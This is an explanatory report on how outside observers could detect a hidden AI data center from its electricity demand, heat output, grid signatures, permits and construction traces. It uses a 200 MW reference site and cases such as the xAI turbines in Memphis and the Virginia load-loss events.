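# Power, Heat and Construction Footprints of an Undeclared AI Data Center

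## What an undeclared AI data center is and who would look for one

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of specialized computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. The largest ones draw as much electricity as a city. An undeclared AI data center is one whose owner hides its existence from other states, from inspectors or from the public. The term comes from arms control, in which a state declares what it has and others check the declaration. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) also uses the term "dark compute" for computing capacity that a state builds in secret to get around an agreement.

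A trained model is a file that its owner can easily copy or hide, but the computers that train a leading model are much harder to hide because they need power, cooling and buildings on an industrial scale. People outside the site can observe some of this.

### Chips, clusters and megawatts

The computers in an AI data center run on AI chips, which are graphics processors (GPUs) such as Nvidia's or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. An AI cluster is a set of these chips wired together to work on one training run, the long computation that produces a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes estimates of AI hardware, treats buildings as one data center if they are close together (less than about 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or operator, and run AI hardware. Its definition does not require a network between the buildings, so a data center and a cluster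 are not always the same thing.

Chips differ in speed, so computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates this by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, then dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the H100's peak. Newer chips each count as several H100-equivalents. The running example in the rest of this report, called the reference site, has 100,000 H100-equivalents in H100 servers.

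Such a site has two power figures. IT power is the electricity that servers, storage and network equipment use, about 145 megawatts (MW) for the reference site. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling, conversion losses and lighting, and comes to about 200 MW. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Operators usually report it as an average over a year (Google's was 1.09 in 2025). Epoch AI instead uses peak PUE, the ratio of the two capacities, which tends to be higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. The same 145 MW of computers would then need a connection of 174 to 203 MW.

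Power is the rate of energy use. A machine that draws 1 MW for an hour uses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy, and a million MWh make one terawatt-hour (TWh). At full load all year, the reference site would use 200 MW × 8,760 hours, or about 1.75 TWh. Real sites use less because of idle time and maintenance. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, which would be 1.05–1.4 TWh for this site. A searcher will encounter both quantities, because engineers size transformers and cooling plant for peak power, while national statistics give total energy use.

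### The chain from chips to heat

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and AI chips do this in very little space. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs covers about half a square meter of floor and draws over 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes. Racks in other data centers commonly draw a tenth of that. Fans and ordinary air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The liquid warms a separate water circuit, which carries the heat to large machines outdoors that release it into the air.

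Each link in this chain needs equipment. Electricity comes in through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage from the transmission line, or from a plant on the site that doesn't use the public grid (behind-the-meter power). Most sites also have rows of diesel generators for outages. Chillers or cooling towers remove the heat. Factories have to make all this equipment, trucks have to deliver it, and workers have to install it. Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power, about two thirds of it for servers and networks, so the reference site would cost around $5.5 billion. About 3,000 people were working in July 2025 at the much larger Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI.

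People who search for hidden facilities call such a trace a signature. Electricity shows up as a load on the grid, or as fuel deliveries and exhaust if the site generates its own. Heat shows up as warm surfaces and as fans on the roof or beside the walls. Construction leaves cleared land, permits, orders, customs records and workers who know where the site is. Not every observer has access to every signature. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, point out that a state can use satellites without anyone's consent, but needs access to the airspace to use aircraft and a utility's cooperation to get electricity records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add that a state might also get grid data by espionage.

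These signatures are physically linked, so one can be used to check another. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six separate sources on power, some based on reported figures and others on cooling equipment or chips. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. The estimates agree well, but Abilene's backers publicize the site, and cross-checks were readily available.

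### The reference site beside the largest known sites

In September 2024, the largest site in Epoch AI's historical series was Colossus 1 in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) had 100,000 H100-equivalents. xAI trained its model Grok 4 on roughly that many. The record has doubled about every seven months since, and two years later the top sites are about ten times as large.

The table gives estimates from November 2026. Its last column divides computing capacity by IT power.

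| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
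| Reference site | (example) | 145 | 100,000 | 690 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures are capacities, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the first three could easily be wrong. Larger sites are coming, including Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which Epoch expects to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

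The last column matters for estimating computing capacity from electricity use. 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 81 MW of IT power with chips as efficient as those at Abilene, but about 210 MW with the mix of Huawei's Ascend chips that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates for the site in Inner Mongolia. So a state that has to rely on less efficient chips leaves a larger trace for the same computing capacity, and the number of H100-equivalents behind a measured load of 150 MW is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Horinger is the site in the table most like the reference site, and outsiders could estimate its size from satellite images, company statements and what they knew of chip supplies.

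The largest known sites may also not be the largest that exist. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's collection total 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, but Epoch estimates that they hold only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%). Most of the rest is probably in smaller or less conspicuous sites that nobody is trying to hide, but large sites may be missing too. In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt site equipped with Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. The site is not among Epoch's five largest operating sites, possibly because it is only partly running or because the report is wrong.

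### Who would look

One group that would look for undeclared data centers is the inspectors of a treaty limiting AI training, though no such treaty exists yet. Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would cap or license the training of the most capable models, because they fear catastrophic misuse or the loss of human control. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which cap the computation that may go into one model, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At its theoretical peak, the reference site would perform 10²⁵ operations in 14 hours and 10²⁷ in about 58 days. Real training runs below the peak and takes longer, but a site with a tenth of the capacity of today's largest could still exceed any of the four caps within months, so a site of this size is worth finding.

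Under an AI treaty, inspectors would need to search for hidden data centers as well as watch the declared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that inspectors must verify both that declared uses of computing follow the rules and that no undeclared uses exist, including in hidden data centers. A cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of getting caught, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites adds little if hidden sites are unlikely to be found. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same view, but add that if inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would need to search only for chips already in circulation when the treaty began. It is far from certain that such tracking would work.

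In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But one scheme they describe puts special monitoring hardware inside data centers, and inspectors can install it only in buildings they know about.

Intelligence services have a reason to search even without a treaty. A state that fears a rival's AI project may want to deter it by threatening sabotage or attack, but Teague and colleagues note in passing that the threat is not credible unless the state knows where the project is. Data centers have already become targets. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, and Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had struck the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and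 intelligence operations. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts the attack, describes data centers as "costly to conceal" and notes that the loss of cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. The attack is evidence of motive, but the targets were ordinary commercial sites, so it is little evidence of how well a service could find a hidden one. A service can act on its findings without showing them to anyone, but Baker and colleagues note that intelligence findings are harder for third parties to verify.

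Among the people who look for AI data centers, public researchers are the ones who publish their methods. Epoch AI started its collection in November 2025 with 13 American sites, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives the purpose as informing the public, policymakers and investors about construction whose true scale had been unclear. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares satellite images with company announcements for a site in the United Arab Emirates and for xAI's site in Memphis, and finds that the two do not always match. Most of these searches begin with a hint from the owner or the press, but Epoch's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about while looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park. Epoch concludes that a gigawatt-scale project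 is very hard to keep secret because its cooling equipment is visible from orbit. That seems right for a gigawatt-scale site built in the open, but the reference site is a fifth of that size and its owner would be trying to hide it.

### Three questions about a suspect site

Someone investigating a suspicious site has to find out whether a large facility exists there, whether it is an AI data center, and what its owner does with it. Each question requires different evidence, and answering one may not answer the next.

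Freshly cleared land or an unexplained 200 MW load can show that something is there. To tell whether it is an AI site, Epoch AI looks for three features together: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and a substation. Warehouses and most factories lack this combination. The test can miss AI sites, since Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. It can also flag conventional data centers, which need cooling, generators and a substation too.

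How a data center is used is the hardest question to answer from outside. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used". Even when a site is not hidden, Epoch often cannot tell which company rents the chips or how many it rents, and one building may be used to train a model, answer customers' queries and run experiments at the same time. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a site's energy use could give a rough estimate of how much computation it has done, but they expect this to reveal only large violations. More detailed answers require access to the chips, the network between them or the staff.

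This reference covers the first two questions, existence and type. If a treaty required states to declare their large AI data centers, answering those two would be nearly enough to establish a breach, because an undeclared site would violate the treaty whatever it was computing. An intelligence service deciding whether to disrupt a site would still want an answer to the third, what the site is computing.

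## How much electricity a large AI cluster needs and how it gets it

Anyone who knows how many AI chips a site holds, and of what type, can work out its electricity demand in two steps. Epoch AI uses these formulas:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server power per chip is the chip's own draw plus its share of the power used by the server's other parts, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The factor of 1.14 accounts for the power used by equipment outside the servers, mainly network switches and management computers.

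Nvidia's data sheet for a server with eight H100 chips lists a maximum draw of about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip. The reference site's 100,000 chips would then need 127.5 MW for servers and about 145 MW for all IT equipment. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the round figure of 200 MW for facility power is near the top of the possible range.

Colossus 1, which had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, offers a rough check on the formula. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts it at 140 MW when xAI brought it online, which is close to the calculated IT power. But if the 140 MW includes cooling, the formula overestimates by 25 to 45%.

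The multipliers are rough too. Epoch AI took the 1.14 from a reference design for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. It got the 1.4 by averaging two outside estimates, 1.44 and 1.35, and notes that real sites will differ because some chillers are twice as efficient as others. For Blackwell systems, the overheads multiply to 2.44, so only about 41% of a site's peak power reaches the AI chips.

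### The same computing capacity on newer chips

Nvidia lists its current chip, Rubin, at a peak of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, equivalent to 8.8 H100s. Matching the reference site's capacity would take about 11,300 Rubin chips, which fill 157 racks at 72 chips each. Nvidia rates a rack at 227 kW at its highest power setting, so the racks would draw about 36 MW. Adding 14% for other equipment gives 41 MW of IT power.

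The table compares this with the chips at two sites from Epoch's collection.

| Chips | IT power for 100,000 H100-equivalents (MW) | Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend mix, as at Horinger | 210 | 252–294 |
| Nvidia H100 (reference site) | 145 | 174–203 |
| Mix at Stargate Abilene | 81 | 97–113 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 41 | 49–57 |

Two vendors' figures lie at or below the low end of the last row. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, plans 5 MW for every 1,152 Rubin chips, which works out to 49 MW in total. Nvidia claims that a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which would bring the total down to 28 MW. But this depends on software that moves power between racks on the assumption that they will not all need their maximum at once, and Nvidia concedes that training leaves less slack for this than answering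 users' queries does. For a site built for training, 49 to 57 MW is the safer estimate.

The power footprint of the same computing capacity has fallen by more than 70% in two chip generations. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, which halves the power needed for a fixed amount of computing about every two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a faster rate of 1.6 times a year, which halves it in 18 months. Either rate makes it harder for a treaty to rely on electricity use to find sites above a fixed computing limit, because the power that corresponds to the limit keeps falling.

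A searcher usually has to estimate the number of chips from the measured load. For known companies, Epoch infers the type of chip from its purchase records, and assumes that chips go into service about a quarter after their sale. An undeclared site may not appear in such records, and without them a 200 MW load is consistent with anything from about 69,000 H100-equivalents on Huawei's chips to about 410,000 on Rubin, a sixfold range. Knowing which chips a state can get narrows this range far more than measuring the load more precisely would.

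### From peak power to yearly energy

Rated power is an upper limit, and so is the 1.75 TWh a year that the reference site would use at full load. Nvidia describes a rack's rating as a planning figure and "not a prediction of observed workload power".

How far a site's electricity use falls below the ceiling depends on whether it trains models or answers users' queries. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training servers run at 80% of their computing capacity on average, that servers answering queries will run at only 20–30% in 2030, and that an idle AI server still draws 20–30% of its rated power. If power rises in a straight line from 20% of its rated value at idle to 100% at full use, a 200 MW site that only trains models would use about 1.5 TWh a year, and one that answers queries at 20% of its computing capacity would use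 about 0.6 TWh.

Smith and colleagues had little reliable data on the training figure, so they widened their range for it. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, thinks the average for training clusters is probably closer to 70%. A yearly total of 1 TWh could come from a 200 MW site in mixed use or from a site of about 140 MW that trains models around the clock.

### What a grid connection exposes

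Large AI clusters usually get their electricity from the public grid. A 200 MW site needs a high-voltage line and its own substation, and the owner has to ask the utility for the connection. In the request, the owner gives the most power the site will ever draw, plus a margin, so the utility has a record of almost exactly the figure a searcher wants.

Outsiders rarely get to see a data center's request for grid power, even in the United States. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that the company tracks more than 10,000 planned power projects but found no public queue to download for data centers, as there is for power plants. Some grid operators publish news of large new customers, as MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, did in 2024.

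Cleanview's three researchers spent most of a summer assembling their list from state permits for backup generators, investor presentations, company websites and local newspaper reports of county meetings. Owners often file under another name. Meta used a company called Wildcat LLC, and the Texas permit database holds 312 pages on the Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center. These names did not hide the projects from anyone who read the files, because a permit application for a site of this kind typically gives the address, the number of buildings and the size of the generators.

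The substation is easier to find than the paperwork. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on top, and Epoch estimated the Abilene site's power partly from its substations. In China and some other countries, a plain rectangular building often covers the equipment. An analyst can still identify the substation by the cables coming out of the building, but has a harder time judging its capacity.

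### What on-site power exposes

Getting a grid connection is slow, partly because transformers take a long time to arrive, and Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have turned to generating their own electricity, mostly from natural gas. Few sites stay off the grid permanently. Stargate Abilene started on gas turbines, with a grid connection to follow, and Epoch expects almost every site to have a substation eventually.

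Gas turbines need a pipeline and exhaust stacks. In the United States they also need an air permit, and the application often contains blueprints.

Diesel generators are standard for backup, and their permits list the number and size of the generators. Plans for one of Amazon's data centers for the AI developer Anthropic include 238. A site's generators often have enough combined capacity to match its peak power, but at the largest AI sites their capacity is increasingly much lower, so an estimate based on generators can be far below the site's actual power. American operators hardly ever run them for long, because a plant that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a much more demanding permit, and Epoch AI estimates that generators totaling about a gigawatt could reach that limit within hours. A government could exempt its own secret site from such a rule but would still have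 to deliver the fuel. Diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy per liter, and a generator turns about 40% of it into electricity, so producing 200 MW would take about 1.2 million liters a day, or 40 large tanker trucks.

A nuclear reactor avoids the pipeline, the exhaust stacks and the trucks. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts for AI training, though not easily. Only a handful of states build such reactors. A reactor also typically converts only about a third of its heat into electricity, so supplying 200 MW would release about 400 MW of waste heat in addition to the data center's own.

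Batteries only store electricity, and Ostrovsky notes that they run down after a few hours. Running the reference site for four hours would take 800 MWh of storage. Data centers mostly use batteries to back up or smooth another supply, and analysts can recognize the space the batteries take up. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's notes on Colossus 2, in which the researchers judged from images that the battery facility looked complete and the turbines connected. From this and posts by Elon Musk, they concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running. Analysts would not have such posts from the owner of an undeclared site.

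### The xAI turbines in Memphis

The best-known dispute over on-site power concerns the turbines at xAI's Colossus 1. The fullest account is the timeline in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, published by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group that represents opponents of the turbines, so it gives one side's version.

The Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced the project on June 5, 2024, after local officials had negotiated privately with xAI for months. It gave few details about the power supply. The local utility was still upgrading its network, and xAI soon began installing gas turbines. Residents noticed them first. On August 1 the center asked the Shelby County Health Department for all permits covering the site, and the department answered that it had no such records. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, months after the site had started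 up.

On April 9, 2025, the center and a partner called Southwings photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines. A few days later the mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were running. The photographs could not show how many were running, because an idle turbine can look much like a working one. So on April 24 the center and Southwings returned to take thermal images. According to Gas Outlook, a news site that covers the gas industry, 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat.

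Heat is good evidence that a turbine is running or has only just stopped, but it does not show how much power the turbine delivers. One flight also cannot establish what was running on the day the mayor spoke. Still, the gap between 33 and 15 is large, and it seems more likely that the mayor's figure was wrong than that extra turbines were running briefly on the day of the flight. If the turbines were of similar size, an estimate of the site's generation based on the permit application would have been wrong by a factor of two.

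In May the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) reported that the Chamber had announced xAI would remove some of the turbines, without saying how many. On June 17 the center gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and xAI then removed all the turbines that lacked permits. The health department approved the other 15 on July 2. It also maintained that companies could run "temporary" turbines without a permit. The center appealed, and in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency contradicted the department, stating that even portable or temporary turbines need permits.

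By then much the same thing had happened at Colossus 2. Its turbines stand across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where an xAI affiliate had bought the site of a former power plant in July 2025. The first public sign of them was noise, which neighbors began to complain about in November. The news outlet Floodlight then filmed the site with a thermal drone for *'A different set of rules'*. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both Floodlight and the center, says the investigation found more than a dozen turbines without permits. In January 2026 xAI applied to run 41 turbines there, and Mississippi approved them in March. The NAACP sued in April and asked the court in May to order a shutdown while the case continues.

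The turbines' exhaust also raised nitrogen dioxide levels nearby. University of Tennessee researchers used NASA data to find a 3% increase near Colossus 1 after the site opened, but an increase that small would be little help in finding a site whose location was unknown.

Neither site was secret, and private groups could fly over both. Even so, the Memphis permit files contained no record of the 35 turbines that in effect made up a power station there. They were discovered only through neighbors and a thermal camera.

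### What a state can keep off the record

Paper traces exist because the law requires someone to file a document and an authority to disclose it. Epoch finds that permit disclosure varies among local governments in the United States and varies more between countries. A state that owns the grid company and controls its regulators and press can cut off this source almost completely. The connection request stays inside the utility, and the regulator issues no air permit or keeps it secret. A site funded from a state budget has no investors to inform. In Memphis, the health department's reply that it had no permits was useful because it could be compared with the turbines residents had seen. A government with something to hide would probably not answer the same request or would answer it falsely.

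The searcher would also lose early warning. Epoch relies on permits to learn what is planned for a site, especially before construction begins. Physical traces appear only once work has started, and they are less specific, since a 200 MW substation could also serve a factory.

An undeclared data center leaves physical traces whether or not anyone cooperates. The reference site needs 200 MW of electricity, which must arrive over power lines or be generated on site from fuel or a reactor, and nearly all of it is released as heat. To hide these traces, the state can roof over the substation, bury the cable or close its airspace to private planes and drones. Satellites may detect the construction of a roof or trench. Closing the airspace is more effective, because thermal images from orbit are much coarser than those from a low flight, and an analyst using satellite images might not be able to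 repeat the count of 33 hot turbines out of 35.

The physical traces at each site get smaller if the owner divides the cluster among many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that spreads 100,000 H100s over 20 data centers and trains one model across all of them. They estimate that each site would need about 6 MW, the same as 5,500 American homes. Epoch's overhead estimates would raise that to 9 or 10 MW. With Rubin chips, each site's share of the computing would fit into eight racks and draw less than 3 MW. Scher and Thiergart conclude that power demand would not reveal such a small secret site, and that inspectors should prioritize tracking the chips from the factory onward.

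That seems right for a single site of 5,000 chips. The whole plan depends on training across distant sites without losing too much efficiency. Scher and Thiergart expected this to become feasible, but they based that on what they call a cursory reading of the research. The owner would also need 20 buildings, 20 power connections and 20 groups of workers who know what is inside.

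## What an AI cluster's load looks like from the grid

A 200 MW load could belong to a factory, a mine or a data center, but its pattern over time can narrow the choice. Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than at night, while computing facilities run around the clock, with a load that Koopmanschap and Barten describe as high, continuous and flat.

Over seconds, the load of a site training a large model is much less steady, because the chips in a training run work in step. Each chip processes its own share of the data, then all of them exchange results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. No chip can start the next round until the exchange is finished. A chip draws close to its maximum power while computing and little more than its idle power while exchanging. Power also drops, less often, when the cluster saves a copy of the unfinished model. Since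 thousands of chips pause at the same moment, their drops in power add up instead of averaging out.

### How large and how fast the swings are

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. Power can drop from about once a second to once every tens of seconds, and most of the variation in the readings was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Choukse and colleagues put the power swings at tens of megawatts within one data center and say the largest jobs could reach hundreds.

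*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates the swing for 100,000 H100s, the size of the reference site. An H100 draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. The power supplies lose a tenth of what they take in, so each pause cuts the demand on the grid by 600 ÷ 0.9 = 667 watts per chip, or 66.7 MW in all. That is a third of the site's facility power. If the chips compute for 80% of each cycle, the load forms a lopsided square wave, and the part of it at the main frequency has this amplitude:

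(2/π) × 66.7 MW × sin(π × 0.8) ≈ 25 MW

The rest lies at multiples of that frequency. *EasyRider* (2026) gives a similar figure, with the load of a 50,000-chip job swinging between 7 and 35 MW. Both are upper limits because the calculations assume all the chips work on one job in perfect step. On a real site, some chips are broken, lagging or running other jobs.

Measurements from the grid side are much rarer. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a preprint that reviews 160 documents, describes one from Dominion, the utility in Northern Virginia. Its engineers noticed power swings after outages and took them for a stability problem. A year of recordings from synchrophasors, which are GPS-timed sensors on the transmission network, showed that data center workloads were producing the swings in a regular cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds. So sensors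 outside a site can detect cycles in the computing inside it. But Dominion misinterpreted the swings at first, even though it knew it was looking at data centers.

Dominion also recorded an oscillation at 14.7 Hz that lasted about two hours. The owner of a data center confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery units that bridge short outages. Any data center with the same equipment could do this, whether or not it runs AI. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that training can also produce ripples of 5 to 30 Hz on top of its slow cycle. A signal near 15 Hz is therefore poor evidence of training, and a steady cycle below 3 Hz is better.

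### What the utility can record

The utility's ordinary records don't show the swings. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A 0.40 Hz swing repeats 360 times in 15 minutes, so it averages out and the recorded load looks flat.

A synchrophasor at the site's connection point would capture the slow cycle, but most report 30 or 60 times a second, which is too slow for the faster oscillations. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America's grid, recommends higher rates and wants transmission companies to install disturbance recorders at data centers. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) examines what such recorders can establish when a load suddenly drops. Measurements at the connection point cannot always show whether the computers paused or the site switched to backup power. The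 paper resolves those cases with data on the site's workload, which the owner of an undeclared data center would not provide.

Utilities could also compare substations with each other. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that an operator watching three substations gets three separate alarm panels, even if one training run drives all three loads. It proposes an index that measures the share of the loads' total variation explained by their strongest common pattern, calculated as the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The index is about 1/N for N substations whose loads vary independently and by similar amounts, and it approaches 1 if the loads all move together.

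This could help detect a cluster that its owner has split among 20 small sites. If the sites' loads were independent, the index would be near 0.05, and a shared training rhythm would raise it. But training across distant sites works best when they exchange data rarely, which would weaken the shared rhythm.

### Grid frequency and the Virginia event

Some measurements can be made without the utility's help. All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency of the alternating current is nearly the same everywhere on it, 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When a large load disappears, the generators briefly produce too much power and the frequency rises.

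FNET/GridEye, a network run from the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, records grid frequency with sensors that plug into ordinary wall outlets. It has operated since 2004, according to *Image Embedding of PMU Data for Deep Learning towards Transient Disturbance Classification* (2018), which used its recordings of 145 sudden load losses and 87 oscillations. *Frequency Observations and Statistic Analysis of Worldwide Main Power Grids Using FNET/GridEye* (2019) reports that the sensors cover the world's main grids and take ten readings a second, which is fast enough to follow a 0.40 Hz cycle but not a 14.7 Hz one.

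Data centers became a concern for grid operators after a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that automatic switches tried to put the line back into service three times from each end, and that the voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of load, all of it data centers, dropped off the grid, though the utility had not disconnected any of it.

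Many of the data centers had controls that count voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute make the site switch to its backup supply until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand (NERC, 2025). About 1,260 MW of load dropped off at the third dip and did not return for hours. The grid frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, while operators switched off equipment to bring the voltage down.

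A larger event followed in the same area on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighboring states, a single line fault caused 2,970 MW of data centers to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Cheerla reports that the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports that a loss of 387 MW raised the frequency to 50.341 Hz on Ireland's much smaller grid.

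These events allow a rough estimate of how visible the loss of a 200 MW site would be. The last column of the table assumes that the frequency started at exactly 60 or 50 Hz and that the rise is proportional to the load lost.

| Event | Load lost (MW) | Rise in frequency (Hz) | Rise from losing 200 MW (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, July 2024 | 1,500 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Virginia, July 2026 | 3,800 | 0.092 | 0.005 |
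| Ireland, May 2025 | 387 | 0.341 | 0.18 |

In Ireland, a sensor in a wall outlet would detect the loss. On the eastern American grid, a rise of 0.005 Hz is smaller than the normal variation in frequency. The 25 MW swings of a training run would normally have an even smaller effect, though it could grow if the swings matched one of the grid's natural frequencies. Choukse and colleagues cite a faulty power plant unit in Florida that set off a growing oscillation in January 2019, but that disturbance was about 200 MW.

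Frequency readings also don't give the size of a loss directly. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026) used FNET/GridEye for the frequency of each event but had to take the size in megawatts from NERC's records. A constant load causes no frequency event. The Virginia data centers stood out because they all disconnected at once, and NERC still had to ask their owners why they did.

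Household sensors can add local detail. Ting, which makes them, argues in its account of the July 2026 event that utilities often lack continuous measurements at the customer's end of the network. The company is promoting its own product, but the gap is real. The sensors can also detect voltage distortion, which large banks of power electronics cause. How much of the distortion in homes near data centers comes from the data centers is disputed. Solar inverters and factory motors also distort the voltage, and a household sensor measures the combined effect. A cluster of distorted readings might justify a closer look at an area, but it would be weak evidence of a data center.

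### Loads that look the same

Koopmanschap and Barten list several other customers with flat loads, including cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chemical plants, paper mills, chip factories, refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges. Refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges mostly complicate searches for sites of about 1 MW or less. At 10 MW, the possible sources of confusion include large hospitals, university campuses and an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, which is probably an undercount. At 200 MW, mostly heavy industry, other data centers and the largest cryptocurrency mines remain. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and the biggest reach 500 MW.

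Training swings would rule out many of these. Mining machines work independently, so they don't all pause at once, and a smelter runs steadily. Steel mills are harder to exclude. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas reliability official who compared AI data centers to them because both have "very fast, very large ramps". But an electric furnace's load varies irregularly as the scrap melts, so a swing that repeats every few seconds for weeks would be hard to explain as steelmaking.

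A site's reaction to voltage dips is less useful for telling sites apart. A load that vanishes after a distant line fault and returns hours later probably has backup power and controls like those in Virginia. But cryptocurrency mines also disconnect, and they were involved in 28 of the 32 losses of 100 MW or more that the Texas grid operator has analyzed since January 2023. Cheerla found no conventional data center among those 32. Data centers also respond inconsistently. One site in Dominion's area shed about 20% of its load during one dip, then all of it a few weeks later during a slightly shallower but longer one. New rules in Texas, Ireland and Australia require large computing loads to stay connected through short dips, so these drops should become rarer.

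A searcher would also have little to compare a suspicious load with. Almost all the simulation studies of load swings during AI training that Cheerla reviewed use synthetic load profiles or data from inside the computers. One of these studies notes that outsiders cannot confirm real sites' signatures without the owners' data.

### Smoothing, on-site power and closed grids

Grid companies want to eliminate the power swings from training because these can damage generators. Southern Company, a large American utility group, limits a site's power variation to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. Without smoothing, the reference site would swing by 25 MW, well over the limit. Even operators with nothing to hide therefore have good reason to remove these swings, which are the clearest sign of training.

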